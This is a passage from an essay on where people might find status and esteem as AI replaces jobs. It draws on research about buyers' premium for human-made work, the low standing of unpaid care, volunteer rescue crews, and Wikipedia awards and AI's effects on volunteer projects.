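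People say they prefer human work, but the evidence that they will spend more on it is weaker. In the survey for *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews many studies in which people rated the same paintings as less beautiful and less valuable when they were labeled as AI-made. But Martin Abel of Bowdoin College found that people would pay as much for a piece of writing labeled as AI-written as for one labeled as human-written, even among the 36% who said they valued human writing more.

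The largest recent test found no premium for human work either. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, ran a market for simple computer games with 1,025 participants. Human designers, some of them creative professionals, gave instructions to an AI coding agent, while an AI wrote the instructions for the competing games. Buyers said how much they would pay, up to a dollar, to play a game for about a minute instead of the plain version it was based on. In the first study, they offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the human ones. Across the studies, buyers offered 6.8 cents more for the AI's games when they did not know who had designed them and 6.0 cents more when they did. The 0.8-cent difference could easily be due to chance. Telling buyers that their money would go to the human designer did not help the human games.

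This is good evidence that many people have no strong preference for human-made products as such. It is weaker evidence about rank, because the buyers played alone and could not impress anyone with their purchase. They were also buying cheap entertainment from strangers, and Conlon and Schwardmann caution that music and books, where fans care about particular authors, may be different.

### Proving that a person did the work

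Work can confer rank for being human only if onlookers believe a human did it. Buyers in Conlon and Schwardmann's study guessed that the AI's games had a 59.3% chance of being human-designed and the human games a 58.2% chance. Manufacturers already take advantage of such uncertainty. Alfano and Maffettone mention a British shirtmaker that will embroider a customer's initials on a machine-made shirt, which makes it look handmade.

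Two 2026 papers predict that proof of human origin will become valuable. In one, *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) predict that as AI makes output cheap, profits will go to whoever can verify it, partly through cryptographic records of where it came from. They also expect some human work to move toward areas where its value depends on status and personal connection.

In *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets*, McGurk and Khachaturov (2026) propose rules for such records. Existing systems such as Content Credentials can attach a tamper-evident history to a file, including any use of AI, but this doesn't establish whether a person's judgment made any difference. McGurk and Khachaturov want the record to state who made the final decisions, who is liable for mistakes and which stages a machine carried out. They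 would let workers take their records from one platform to another. They would also forbid constant monitoring and require audits of any system that scores workers on how human they seem.

McGurk and Khachaturov report that in Mandel and Imas's auctions, even slight AI involvement reduced a picture's value far more than the AI's share of the work would suggest. That might explain why the labels in the games experiment had no effect, since buyers learned from them that the human designer had worked with an AI. If buyers are this strict, an honest record of AI use would disqualify most people who use it at all.

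A buyer needs less proof that a human did the work when the worker is in the room, at least until robots become very convincing. McGurk and Khachaturov expect rich buyers to rely at first on knowing the maker personally, and later on formal certificates as imitations improve. They also distinguish paying extra for human work from wanting it more because it costs more, which economists call a Veblen effect. Nobody has yet documented a Veblen effect for human-made goods in markets full of AI output.

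### Who buys the hours

In Alfano and Maffettone's second phase, owning a machine gives no advantage because everyone has one. People would trade hours for hours, and only those whose time others prized could command a lot of other people's time. The result would be quite different if a few people owned something the machines could not make.

Suppose 100 people own all the land in a town, and 1,000 tenants each sell ten hours of work a week. Machine-made goods are free. Work sells for $10 an hour, so each tenant earns $100 a week and pays $90 of it in rent. After rent, the tenants have $10,000 a week between them and the owners have $90,000, which is 90% of the total. Both groups spend all of this money on human work.

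| Per person, per week | Owner | Tenant |
|---|---|---|
| Spendable income | $900 | $10 |
| Hours of work bought | 90 | 1 |
| Hours of work sold | 0 | 10 |

The tenants sell every hour they offer, so in this sense the wish for status has kept them employed. But each owner buys the whole working week of nine tenants, while a tenant gets back one hour for every ten he works. If rank depends on how much of other people's time a person can buy, the owners rank far above everyone else. Every tenant buys one hour, so none gains rank over the others. Doubling everyone's money would only double the price of an hour. If the town shared out spendable income equally, each person could buy about nine hours, and people would have to compete for rank through whose time they bought rather than how much.

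The example also takes for granted that owners want to spend their money on human work. The economist Philip Trammell examines this assumption in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He first shows how even a mild taste for human work could come to dominate spending. Let a person's wellbeing be

u(K, L) = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)),

where K is the amount of machine-made goods the person has and L is the amount of human work. Machines can add up to 10 units of wellbeing and human work at most 1. But each further machine-made good adds less than the one before, and once there are enough of them, their price falls faster than their quantity grows. If L stays at 1, human work takes 9% of spending when K is 1, 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10.

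Trammell nevertheless doubts that human work will keep a large share of income. Land and historical artifacts will also stay scarce and compete for the same money. Contests such as lawsuits and wars will compete for it too, because each side wants to outspend the other. Buyers also have limited time, and an evening spent with a human performer can't be spent on something a machine may do much better. A reply posted under Imas's essay, evidently by Trammell, adds that people have become hundreds of times richer since the Dark Ages and still spend almost nothing on human performers, because inventors kept giving them other things to buy. In the United States, wages in all of arts, entertainment and recreation total less than 0.6% of GDP.

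Imas partly answers the historical point. Craftsmen lost their customers to factories when most households were too poor to pass up cheap shirts, and households that already have plenty of them might choose differently. Trammell's case about how far demand for human work will reach still seems stronger. He warns that even if human work kept a substantial share of income, most of that income could go to a few stars. McGurk and Khachaturov are more confident about the premium for human work, but they likewise expect it to be high for each worker and support few livelihoods. They expect most buyers to be people who profit from owning AI.

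Buyers who want rank could hire more people than they have time to deal with, because an owner who wants to be seen with nine attendants does not have to talk to them. But this kind of demand benefits the attendants least.

### Whether the seller gains standing

Veblen called a footman's idleness vicarious leisure, because the footman performed it and his master received the honor. A good servant even had to make a show of knowing his place. When a purchase is impressive because it shows that the buyer can command another person's time, it tends to put the seller below the buyer.

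Veblen noted exceptions such as the master of the king's horse and the queen's lady-in-waiting, whose posts carried honor partly because of whom they served. A surgeon or a celebrated chef also sells personal services without losing rank, and clients boast of securing an appointment because other people want one and cannot get it. The same kind of scarcity raised bids in Imas and Madarász's experiments. A seller therefore gains standing when buyers want that person in particular. If any human will do, as in the town with 1,000 interchangeable tenants, the buyer can replace a worker within the hour. Few people can be celebrated chefs, although smaller circles might each have their own.

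Nurses and teachers fall between famous workers and interchangeable ones. A patient whom the same nurse has looked after for years would not see her as interchangeable. Care also earns some respect from strangers, and Americans placed home-care aides two boxes above janitors on a ladder of occupational prestige. They were rating work that people need, however, and might think less of an aide whom a rich family kept on for show. McGurk and Khachaturov fear that even professional care will change when the worker's presence is the thing for sale. Workers would then have to sell their personhood along with their labor, which they call "a new idiom of subordination." Women, migrants and people on low incomes do much of this work, and platforms that control certification could keep the premium for themselves. Collier adds that relational jobs would tend to go to people with the right connections.

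Sellers may lose less pride than rank. In Conlon and Schwardmann's market, 80.7% of designers were at least moderately proud of their games. Watching an AI design a game reduced their pride in later games by a small amount, 0.14 standard deviations. This is mildly encouraging, given Cordasco and Véliz's fear that people cannot take pride in work a machine does better. But the designers spent less than an hour on the task and did not depend on it for their social standing.

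Alfano and Maffettone think that workers could find a purpose in satisfying other people's wants, including the want for status. They also expect free goods to work like a generous basic income, allowing people to turn down jobs they find degrading. An employer who wanted company at dinner would then have to behave well enough that people would accept the job. A Victorian housemaid, by contrast, could seldom afford to leave. The tenants in the example would not have this freedom either, because they would still owe $90 a week in rent.

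## Raising the standing of unpaid care

Most care is unpaid. Parents look after children, and grown children look after parents, without wages or contracts, and this work may outlast almost anything people now do for pay. Infants and very frail people cannot live without it. It is also hard work, such as sitting up all night with a feverish child. People often want care from a particular person. A girl who wakes from a nightmare wants her own father, even if a stranger would be more skillful at comforting her. Her father has little reason to feel that a machine should be there instead, as a worker in a preserved job might. If groups give esteem for contribution, as Ridgeway argues, care looks like an obvious successor to employment as a source of status.

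But the father is irreplaceable because his daughter is attached to him, and nobody else shares that attachment. Strangers do not see him at the bedside and have no reason of their own to prefer him. To raise the standing of care, a society would have to get other people to respect someone like him for meeting one child's need.

### Who does the work

The International Labour Organization's *The impact of care responsibilities on women's labour force participation* (2024) reports that care kept 748 million people out of the labor force in 2023, 708 million of them women and 40 million men. The United Nations' *International Day of Care and Support* page says women do 76.2% of all unpaid care, 3.2 times as much as men, while UN Women's *What is unpaid care work and how does it power the economy* (2025) gives a ratio of 2.5. So men do a fair amount of care, but women outnumber them by about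 18 to one among people whose care keeps them out of the labor force, and very few men could answer "care" when a stranger asks what they do.

The gap is narrower in the United States. In the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026), women living with children under six spent 2.8 hours a day in 2025 on childcare as their main activity, and men spent 1.7. Men and women whose youngest child was six or older together averaged 47 minutes. Parents are on call for much longer, but hands-on childcare takes up only a few years of most adults' lives, and some adults never have children. If unpaid care is to give people status throughout adulthood, much of it would have to be care of the old.

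### Why people praise care and rank it low

Parreñas and Marchetti (2026) describe unpaid care as "socially valued while relegated as women's work in the family." A German survey from 2017 and 2018 gives a rough measure of the standing of people who do this work. In *Das Ansehen von Hausfrauen in Deutschland*, Stache, Ebner and Rohrbach-Schmidt (2022) analyzed how 1,089 people rated the standing of housewives from 0 to 10, and compared these ratings with those of the unemployed and of paid jobs.

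| Group | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Unemployed people | 2.54 |
| Unskilled and semi-skilled jobs | 4.40 |
| Housewives | 4.75 |
| Skilled jobs, usually requiring vocational training | 5.52 |
| Specialist jobs | 6.01 |
| Highly complex jobs, usually requiring a degree | 6.38 |

Housewives escape most of the disrespect that unemployed people face for violating the norm that people should work. Their standing is higher than complaints about the low status of care might suggest, though still lower than that of people in any job that requires training.

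According to what sociologists call devaluation theory, people look down on care because women do it. The best evidence for the theory concerns pay. Using American census data from 1950 to 2000, Levanon, England and Allison found in *Occupational Feminization and Pay* (2009) that pay tended to fall after more women entered an occupation. Women's entry may affect prestige less. For *Gender and Jobs* (1983), Bose and Rossi had people rate 110 occupations and concluded that the ratings depended mainly on the job and somewhat on the sex of the person doing it. Nursing also fits the theory poorly. Most nurses are women, and they do much of what a housewife does for a sick relative, yet Stache and colleagues cite research finding that Germans hold skilled care jobs in high regard.

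Unpaid care may earn little esteem because people do not see what carers do. Work inside the home has few witnesses, and national accounts leave it out. Its largest benefits also arrive decades later and go partly to others, since today's children will pay for the pensions of people who raised none. The economist Nancy Folbre has long argued that this is one reason markets underpay care. The delay and spread of the benefits could lower esteem too, by making carers' contributions harder to notice.

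People also have no agreed way to tell an excellent parent from an ordinary one, and parenting has no ranks like those a carpenter rises through from apprentice to master. In the German survey, people with any vocational or university qualification rated housewives about 0.8 to 0.9 points lower than people with none did, and it made little difference which qualification they had. Stache and colleagues see this as the mark of a society that judges people by certificates. Earlier American researchers found that homemakers' average rating was near the middle but that individual ratings varied widely, apparently because people were unsure how to rank them.

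A housewife usually lives on someone else's income, and researchers used to assign her the status of her husband's job. Women seem to mind this dependence more than men do. They rated housewives one point lower than men did, after adjusting for age, education and employment. The gap was only 0.3 points between men and women with jobs, but 2.1 points between those without. Men born since 1990 rated housewives much more highly than women of the same age did. Stache and colleagues could not tell whether these young men wanted a traditional marriage or feared competing with women for jobs. Either way, men may find it easier to rate housewives highly because few of them expect to take on the role.

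The survey cannot separate these explanations, but comparing paid carers helps a little. Domestic workers are paid but still rank low in most respects. Global Issues' *Four in five domestic workers lack formal job protections, UN finds* (2026) reports that there were 80 million of them in 2025, that 77.2% were women, and that their monthly earnings were 53.3% of other employees'. Like housewives, they work in private homes, mostly without credentials. Nurses have pay, credentials and colleagues who watch them work. So credentials and witnesses probably matter a good deal, and pay alone does little for status. If that is right, paying mothers would not by itself earn them much more respect.

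### What dependence does to carers

Staying home to care for others does not seem to harm people's wellbeing in itself. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* cites a study in which mothers' wellbeing depended most on whether their situation matched their wishes. Mothers who stayed at home but wanted a job did worst, even compared with mothers who worked mainly for the money and would rather have been at home. The amount of care also matters. Grandparents who babysit now and then tend to have better mental health, while those who raise their grandchildren often suffer from the strain, grandfathers more than grandmothers.

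Carers who depend on a partner's income lose some of their say at home. Economists often model a marriage as a bargain in which each spouse's share depends on how well they could live alone. Suppose a couple has $1,000 a week to spend on themselves. If they separated, he would have $600 from his job and she would have $100, so living together gains them $300. If they split that gain equally, he gets $750 and she gets $250.

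Suppose the government pays $200 a week for the care she does. If the money goes to her, and she would keep it after a separation, she ends up with $450 and he still has $750. If it goes into his pay, he ends up with $950 and she still has $250. If the couple pooled all their money, it would not matter which of them was paid. Lundberg, Pollak and Wales tested this in *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?* (1997), using a British reform of the late 1970s that replaced a tax allowance, which mostly raised fathers' take-home pay, with a benefit paid to mothers. Families then spent more on women's and children's clothing relative to men's. Clothing is a small part of a family's budget, but this change is hard to explain if couples pool their money.

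A wage also makes it easier to leave a marriage. *She Left, He Left* (Sayer, England and colleagues, 2011) found that unhappy American wives were more likely to leave if they had jobs, but happy wives were not. Earlier years at home can leave people much poorer if they divorce late. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* reports that after a divorce past the age of 50, women's standard of living fell by 45% on average and men's by 21%. These figures come from research by the sociologists I-Fen Lin and Susan Brown, who also found that both sexes lost about half their wealth. Women's incomes fell further than men's, and women generally made up the difference only by finding a new partner.

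### Attempts to reward care

Pension credits offset some of this loss. Germany has counted time spent raising children toward the state pension since 1986. For a child born in 1992 or later, one parent gets three years of credit, as if they had earned the average wage. A mother draws this money in her own name, decades later, whether or not she is still married. The credits have had no obvious effect on respect. They had existed for about thirty years when Germans rated housewives below skilled workers, and Stache and colleagues cite a survey in which only about 10% of mothers felt that society recognized what they did. The figures might have been even lower without the credits, but mothers would probably have noticed a large rise in their standing.

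Payments to carers can reduce respect for them if the rules treat recipients as suspects. Britain's Carer's Allowance requires at least 35 hours of care a week. In 2025–26 it paid £83.30 a week, or at most £2.38 an hour, and a carer who earned slightly more than the limit from a job lost the whole allowance. In 2024 *The Guardian* reported that officials were demanding repayment from tens of thousands of carers, many of whom had gone over the limit by small amounts without realizing it. Officials had also prosecuted some carers for fraud, which left some with criminal records.

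In *The Case for a Participation Income* (1996), the British economist Anthony Atkinson proposed a basic income for everyone who took part in society, whether by working for pay, studying, caring for a dependent or doing approved voluntary work. People who were retired, ill or looking for work would also qualify. Atkinson thought voters would accept this more readily than money without conditions. It would count both a mother and an engineer as contributors, which is as close as a benefit system can come to changing the norm that people should work. But De Wispelaere and Stirton argued in *The Public Administration Case against Participation Income* (2007) that officials could not verify activities like family care without either intruding on people or letting nearly everyone through. If they let everyone through, the scheme would amount to an unconditional basic income with more paperwork,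 and receiving it would not show that someone had contributed. No country has adopted the full scheme, so its effect on respect is a guess.

The philosopher Nancy Fraser doubted that paying carers would be enough. *After the Family Wage* (1994) considers one world where women work for pay as men do, and another where carers receive allowances that put them on a par with workers. Fraser expected that under the allowance system women would still do the care and people would still think of it as women's work. She proposed a universal caregiver model, in which men too would normally combine paid work with care, as women did. Jobs would be designed on the assumption that every worker had someone to look after.

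Parental leave reserved for fathers is a partial test of Fraser's model and the best evidence that respect can change. UN Women reports that each parent in Iceland gets six months of paid leave and that fathers take nearly 90% of theirs. Norway reserved some weeks for fathers in 1993. Dahl, Løken and Mogstad, in *Peer Effects in Program Participation* (2014), compared men whose colleagues or brothers had become fathers just before and just after that reform. When the reform led a man to take leave, his colleagues became 11 percentage points more likely to take it later, and his brothers 15 points. The effect was more than twice as large when the man was a senior manager. The researchers thought that colleagues were learning how the employer would react, and so whether taking leave would damage their reputation. This shows a stigma weakening, which is a smaller change than men gaining rank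 by looking after babies. The manager's greater influence also depended on the rank he already had from his job.

Time banks, which the American lawyer Edgar Cahn developed in the 1980s, reward help with credits instead of money. A member who spends an hour driving a neighbor to the doctor earns a credit for an hour of any other member's help, and every hour counts the same. Gill Seyfang, who studied British time banks in the early 2000s, found that they drew in people who seldom volunteered, including many without jobs, and that members valued being useful to others. This brings respect to people whose neighbors saw them only as needing help. Time banks do less to raise the standing of care, because the rule that all hours are equal stops anyone from earning esteem for doing the work unusually well, and a member cannot usually earn credits by caring for his own mother.

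### The dispute over wages for housework

Feminists have argued since the 1970s about whether payment would free women from housework or tie them to it. Mariarosa Dalla Costa and Selma James, who helped found the Wages for Housework campaign in 1972, held that housewives worked unpaid for employers because they fed, clothed and raised the workforce. Silvia Federici's *Wages Against Housework* (1975) opens, "They say it is love. We say it is unwaged work." Federici argued that as long as people saw housework as part of a woman's nature, they would see a woman who refused to do it as a bad woman. She wanted a wage partly so that women could refuse the work, since they could bargain over a job or turn it down.

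Angela Davis argued against wages for housework in *Women, Race and Class* (1981). Black American women had been paid to clean other people's houses for generations, she wrote, and the money had brought them neither respect nor freedom. She thought a housewife's wage would confirm that housework was a woman's job. Davis wanted public services and industry to take over cooking, cleaning and childcare, so that no one would have to spend her life on them.

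The pay of today's domestic workers supports Davis on standing. Some evidence from Finland suggests that payment can also keep women at home. Finland pays an allowance to parents who look after a small child themselves instead of using public daycare, and nearly all recipients are mothers. Gruber, Huttunen and Kosonen, in *Paying Moms to Stay Home* (2023), found that higher allowances reduced mothers' employment both while their children were small and in later years. Federici could fairly answer that a modest allowance is not a wage and gives nobody the power to refuse the work.

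Carers are in a weak position in any bargaining because they care about the people they look after. Folbre calls them "prisoners of love." A nurse who strikes worries about her patients, and a mother's strike harms her own children first. Even so, on October 24, 1975, about 90% of Iceland's women stopped working for a day, both at home and at their jobs, and many fathers had to take their children to the office. The strike quickly made the women's work visible, and it was an effective threat because the country had nobody else to do that work.

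According to an article in the American socialist journal New Politics, the campaign attracted little public interest, though groups of carers later made similar arguments with more success. Part of Davis's objection was that a housewife's wage would keep women out of better work, but in an economy with few jobs there might be little better work for them to do. Kathi Weeks, in *The Problem with Work* (2011), proposed a basic income as the successor to the campaign's demand, because it gives women money of their own without naming them as the people who do the housework. However, a basic income pays the same amount to people who do no housework, so it gives nobody a reason to think more highly of those who do it.

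### If men lose their jobs too

A shared loss of jobs would at least make bargaining between spouses more equal. If the husband in the earlier example lost his job and both spouses received the same basic income, they would be equally well off living alone, and the same rule would split everything equally, including the laundry.

Carers could rise or fall in the public ranking. On the German scale, housewives stand 2.2 points above the unemployed and only 0.8 below skilled workers. If AI did the skilled work, carers might rise because fewer people would have a better claim to be contributing. But part of their present advantage over the unemployed may come from having an accepted reason not to work. If nobody could find a job, people might see family care as something everyone does, and give it no more credit than they now give to doing one's own shopping.

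Devaluation theory predicts that care would gain standing if more men became carers. The American census evidence fits that prediction only loosely, because it mostly covers occupations that women were entering. Men would also have to want the role, and the present evidence is discouraging. Sayer, England and colleagues found that when a husband had no job, both he and his wife were more likely to leave the marriage. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* cites research showing more distress among husbands who depend entirely on their wives' income than among those who earn about as much as their wives. But these husbands live among men with jobs, and many never chose to stay home. The Norwegian fathers adapted quite readily once leave was normal and someone they looked up to had taken it.

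### AI companions and care robots

AI might also take over much of the care. Machines that cleaned, cooked and lifted people out of bed would remove a lot of drudgery that few carers would miss. Early attempts often failed to do this. In *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), the anthropologist James Wright describes a nursing home that tried a lifting machine, a robotic seal and a small humanoid that led exercise classes. Staff soon gave up on the lifting machine because it was slow to move from room to room, and they had to stand beside the humanoid to get residents to join in. Wright did his fieldwork in the 2010s, and later robots may be more capable, so a theory of carers' status should not depend on robots being clumsy.

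AI already does conversation well, although keeping someone company had seemed harder to automate than lifting them. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2025) found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person. But people still seem to care who is talking. *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (Rubin et al., 2025) reported nine experiments in which more than 6,000 people received sympathetic messages written by an AI. They found the messages more empathic and supportive when they believed a human had sent them, and some preferred to wait for a human reply rather than get an AI's at once. As with handmade goods, this advantage lasts only while people can tell the difference, which is easy when a relative is caring for them in person.

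Children are a harder case because they do not start out wanting a particular person. The girl with the nightmare wants her father because he has come before. If a patient machine had come every night since she was born, she might well call for it instead. Parents who hand over the tiring parts of care could also lose some of what made their children want them. Many would keep getting up at night for that reason, as rich parents with nannies sometimes do. Their neighbors might admire them for it or regard it as a hobby, since the child would have been looked after either way.

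## Earning rank through volunteer service

Volunteer organizations can offer a rank that outsiders recognize, which unpaid care seldom does. When a volunteer lifeboat crew goes out in a storm to help strangers, the whole town soon knows, but few people notice a father sitting up all night with a sick child. The organizations create rank much as professions do, with entry tests, training and grades, and the volunteers often make visible sacrifices as well. But this rank also depends on the public believing that the work matters, and AI may weaken that belief.

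### Lifeboat crews and volunteer firefighters

The Royal National Lifeboat Institution, a charity, rescues people at sea around Britain and Ireland. It employs some full-time mechanics and coxswains (skippers), but most of its several thousand crew members are volunteers. Recruits have to be fit and to live or work close to the station. Only about one in ten has worked at sea, so a teacher or a plumber starts as a trainee and learns from crew members who will have to rely on her in bad weather. She can rise to navigator, mechanic or coxswain. Unlike time banks, which treat every hour of help as equal, a lifeboat station ranks people by what they can do. The charity also awards bronze, silver and gold medals for gallantry. Henry Blogg, a crab fisherman who became coxswain at Cromer in Norfolk, won three golds and four silvers, and the town has a bust of him.

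Volunteering on a lifeboat can be deadly. On December 19, 1981, eight volunteers from the Cornish village of Mousehole took out the Penlee lifeboat to reach a ship drifting toward the rocks in hurricane-force winds. They had got some people off the ship when both vessels sank with everyone aboard. Within a day, enough villagers had volunteered to make up a new crew.

Most launches are much less dramatic. By the charity's count, its lifeboats launched about 9,200 times in 2023 and saved 269 lives, roughly one for every 34 launches. On many other launches, the crew towed in a boat with engine trouble or found nobody in danger. The crews' standing seems to come more from people knowing they will go out when nobody else can than from their everyday usefulness.

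Fire brigades can take many more volunteers than lifeboats can. Germany has about a million volunteer firefighters. In Chile almost all firefighters are unpaid, many pay dues to their own company, and Chileans regularly tell pollsters that they trust firefighters more than nearly any other institution. Many brigades have vacancies. The number of volunteer firefighters in the United States fell from about 898,000 in 1984 to 677,000 in 2020, according to the National Fire Protection Association, and brigades find it especially hard to gather a crew on weekdays, when members are at their jobs.

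These crews are good evidence that people can earn strangers' respect for their skill through unpaid work. Collier feared that people without jobs would fall back on belonging to the right group, and the charity boards in Ostrander's study support her concern. Family connections matter less on these crews, whose members must be able to handle a boat in a gale. But most of today's volunteers also have a job or have retired from one, and nobody knows whether their neighbors would admire them as much if volunteering were the only work they had ever done.

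### Why sacrifice earns respect

The sociologist Robb Willer tested part of the explanation in *Groups Reward Individual Sacrifice* (2009), which reports four laboratory experiments. In the first, according to the abstract of his dissertation, six people played a game in which each could keep some money or put it toward a fund that benefited everyone. Players gave higher status to those who contributed more. They also gave big contributors more influence in a later task, cooperated with them more, and voluntarily gave them more money. In the second experiment, observers who gained nothing from the game also treated big contributors better. So the respect is not just gratitude, which fits the admiration for lifeboat crews among people who never go near the sea.

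The third experiment kept the size of the contribution the same and varied the share of a person's money it used up. Giving $8 out of $10, for example, would earn more status than giving $8 out of $20. In the fourth, players who learned that others respected them for contributing later gave more and felt closer to the group. *The Selfish Hero* describes a study of 24 three-person groups. In each group, one member secretly working with the researchers endured pain and inconvenience so that the group could succeed. These members ended up with more money and higher status than the others.

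In a later paper, *A Status Theory of Collective Action*, Willer argued that people gain status by showing that they place a high value on the group's welfare relative to their own. To show this, they have to make a sacrifice that helps the group, and they earn little respect if they give up nothing or the group doesn't benefit.

If Willer is right, a service would lose its prestige once machines made it pointless, however much hardship the volunteers endured. His experiments do not settle this, because in all of them the contributions were worth something to the group. The third experiment suggests that a greater sacrifice can raise status even when the benefit stays the same. People might also keep believing a service was useful long after it had stopped helping anyone.

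### Rank and awards on Wikipedia

Wikipedia's volunteer editors have their own system of rank. Anyone can edit, but every edit stays in a public history. Experienced editors can gain extra permissions, and some become administrators, who can delete pages and block users. Editors also thank one another with barnstars, small pictures they post publicly on the recipient's page. Editors seldom risk their lives, although *Wikipedia Is Battling for the Soul of the Internet* (The New York Times, 2026) reports that repressive governments have sent some of them to penal colonies.

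Volunteer work has given a role to some people who could not get one from an employer. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект загрожує Вікіпедії* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a *Guardian* article, mentions Ruth Ifcher, who had a doctorate but could not hold an ordinary job because of severe agoraphobia. She took up editing Wikipedia instead.

Barnstars bring no money, so Restivo and van de Rijt (2012), in *Experimental Study of Informal Rewards in Peer Production*, tested whether people work harder after getting one. From the most productive 1% of about 144,000 active editors of English Wikipedia, they excluded those who already had a barnstar or administrative privileges and drew 200 at random. They gave barnstars to half of them and followed everyone for 90 days. Both groups slowed down, as is usual for people selected for being unusually active, but the recipients slowed down less. Over the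 90 days, the median recipient made 1.94 times as many edits as in the month before the award, compared with 1.21 times in the other group, a difference of 60%. Five recipients stopped editing altogether, compared with 14 in the other group.

Other editors later gave barnstars to twelve of the recipients but to only two people in the comparison group. Those twelve had been no more productive than the rest of the recipients. Apparently an award the researchers had handed out at random made people look more deserving. This fits Henrich and Gil-White's account of prestige, in which people decide whom to respect partly by seeing who already has admirers, and it means that some of the rank on Wikipedia comes from luck.

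Awards do not motivate everyone. When Restivo and van de Rijt included less active Wikipedia editors in a second experiment, *No Praise without Effort* (2014), barnstars did not make those editors work more, and fewer of them stayed.

Newcomers responded better to a more official prize. Gallus (2017), in *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards*, worked with respected editors of German-language Wikipedia to set up a monthly award called the Edelweiss with Star. Each month she screened out vandals and advertisers from the latest new editors, which left about 370 people, and chose 150 of them at random. An official page listed the winners. Over eleven months, 1,617 newcomers received the award and 2,390 similar ones did not. In the month after the award, 42% of the winners were active, against 35% of the others. The gap was smaller for work on articles, at 36% against 32%.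 Winners remained more likely to be active in each of the next four quarters, and were more willing to help with the dull work of running the site.

Both experiments mainly measured how much people edited, not how much others respected them. Still, Gallus's winners wrote under pseudonyms in a community they had only just joined, so they could not have expected the award to impress an employer or a neighbor. People seem to want standing even in a group of near strangers. The same anonymity limits how far Wikipedia could replace a job as a source of status, because even an eminent editor may be unknown to her neighbors.

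Groups that rank people by achievement can also become exclusive, as Collier would expect. *Excess reciprocity distorts reputation in online social networks* found that users of Wikipedia and two other sites returned one another's favorable ratings much more often than chance would explain, so reputations there partly reflect traded favors. Gallus notes that new editors are more likely to receive a warning than a welcome. Christophe Henner, a former chair of the board of the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, reports in *Wikipedia at 25* (2026) that 80% of contributors were men in a 2023 survey. He thinks the tools that editors built to fight vandalism also drive away well-meaning beginners.

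Unpaid work can bring leverage too if nobody else will do it. After the Foundation dismissed some of its staff, more than 1,000 editors signed a pledge of solidarity with them and their union. Many suggested a strike in which the most active editors would fix only the worst vandalism, according to Beutler Ink's *Editor strikes and Wikipedia might*.

### Who volunteers, and whether it helps them

Volunteers tend to be happier and healthier than other people. In the research on older adults that *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* reviews, the benefits appear at one hour a week, and going beyond two hours adds little. The benefits are larger for volunteers who feel appreciated.

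Most of this evidence is correlational, and people who are already healthy and sociable are more likely to volunteer. *Is Volunteering a Public Health Intervention?* (Jenkinson et al., 2013) reviewed 40 papers. Studies that followed people over time linked volunteering to less depression and a 22% lower risk of death, but experiments did not confirm these benefits.

Some evidence suggests that volunteering itself helps. Many East Germans volunteered in sports clubs and other groups attached to state-owned firms, and many of these groups collapsed after reunification. Meier and Stutzer, in *Is Volunteering Rewarding in Itself?* (2008), found that people who lost their chance to volunteer became less satisfied with their lives than people whose volunteering had not changed. But the firms were collapsing too, so the effects of the two losses are hard to separate completely. In Baltimore, the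 Experience Corps trial randomly assigned 702 people aged 60 and over either to help in elementary schools for about 15 hours a week or to a comparison group. Gruenewald and colleagues (2016) reported that the helpers felt more strongly that they were contributing to the next generation. People who lose a job may also lose a sense of contribution, but the trial does not show whether volunteering would restore it for a forty-year-old put out of work by AI.

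People without paid work most need a new source of standing, but they are less likely to volunteer than people with jobs. In a 2015 survey by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 27% of employed Americans had volunteered in the past year, compared with 23% of the unemployed and 21% of people outside the labor force. The gap was much wider by education. Among adults aged 25 and over, 39% of college graduates had volunteered, compared with 8% of those who had not finished high school.

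Unemployed people volunteer less than people with jobs, despite having more free time. People often start volunteering because somebody asks them, and a person with colleagues has more people who might ask. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* cites research that attributes unemployed people's withdrawal from clubs largely to financial hardship. It also cites work suggesting that some keep to themselves to avoid stigma. A basic income would help with the hardship, and the stigma might fade if most people were out of work. Neither change would do much for people who left school early and whom nobody asks to volunteer.

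### What AI has done to volunteer projects

Question-and-answer sites have suffered most. On Stack Overflow, programmers earned points by answering one another's questions, and some listed their scores in job applications. *Large Language Models Reduce Public Knowledge Sharing on Online Q&A Platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona et al., 2024) estimates that activity on the site fell by 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release, relative to similar sites that the chatbot should have affected less. The number of questions fell from around 200,000 a month at the site's peak to a few thousand by the end of 2025. The site's experts still have their knowledge and points, but few people ask them questions.

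Open-source projects, in which many volunteers write software that anyone can use, have had the opposite problem of too many contributions. In January 2026, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying for reports of security flaws because people had used AI to flood them with worthless reports.

According to Henner's figures, registered users of Wikipedia and its sister projects made 15.6 million edits a month in 2016 and 21.4 million in 2025, but new registrations fell from 317,000 a month to 202,000. The decline began before ChatGPT was released. Monthly registrations fell by about 6,000 a year between 2016 and 2021, to 286,000, and by about 21,000 a year afterward.

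Automated programs were writing a lot of Wikipedia long before chatbots. *Machines in the Margins* (2025) reports that they make up to 16.5% of edits to the English edition and generated more than half the articles in the Vietnamese one. A single user generated over a million articles, of disputed quality, in Egyptian Arabic. Many of these are short entries filled in from databases, so editors could still distinguish themselves by writing good articles, but chatbots now compete with them at that too.

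Korean Wikipedia's editors adopted AI on their own terms. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (Song, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) examines WikiVault, a tool that one of these editors developed and that others used mainly to translate articles from English. Only 55 people, most of them experienced editors, used it in its first ten months, but it accounted for 11.1% of new articles and 27% of added text. Content began to appear faster than the community could review it, so editors organized new review efforts and eventually limited the tool's use.

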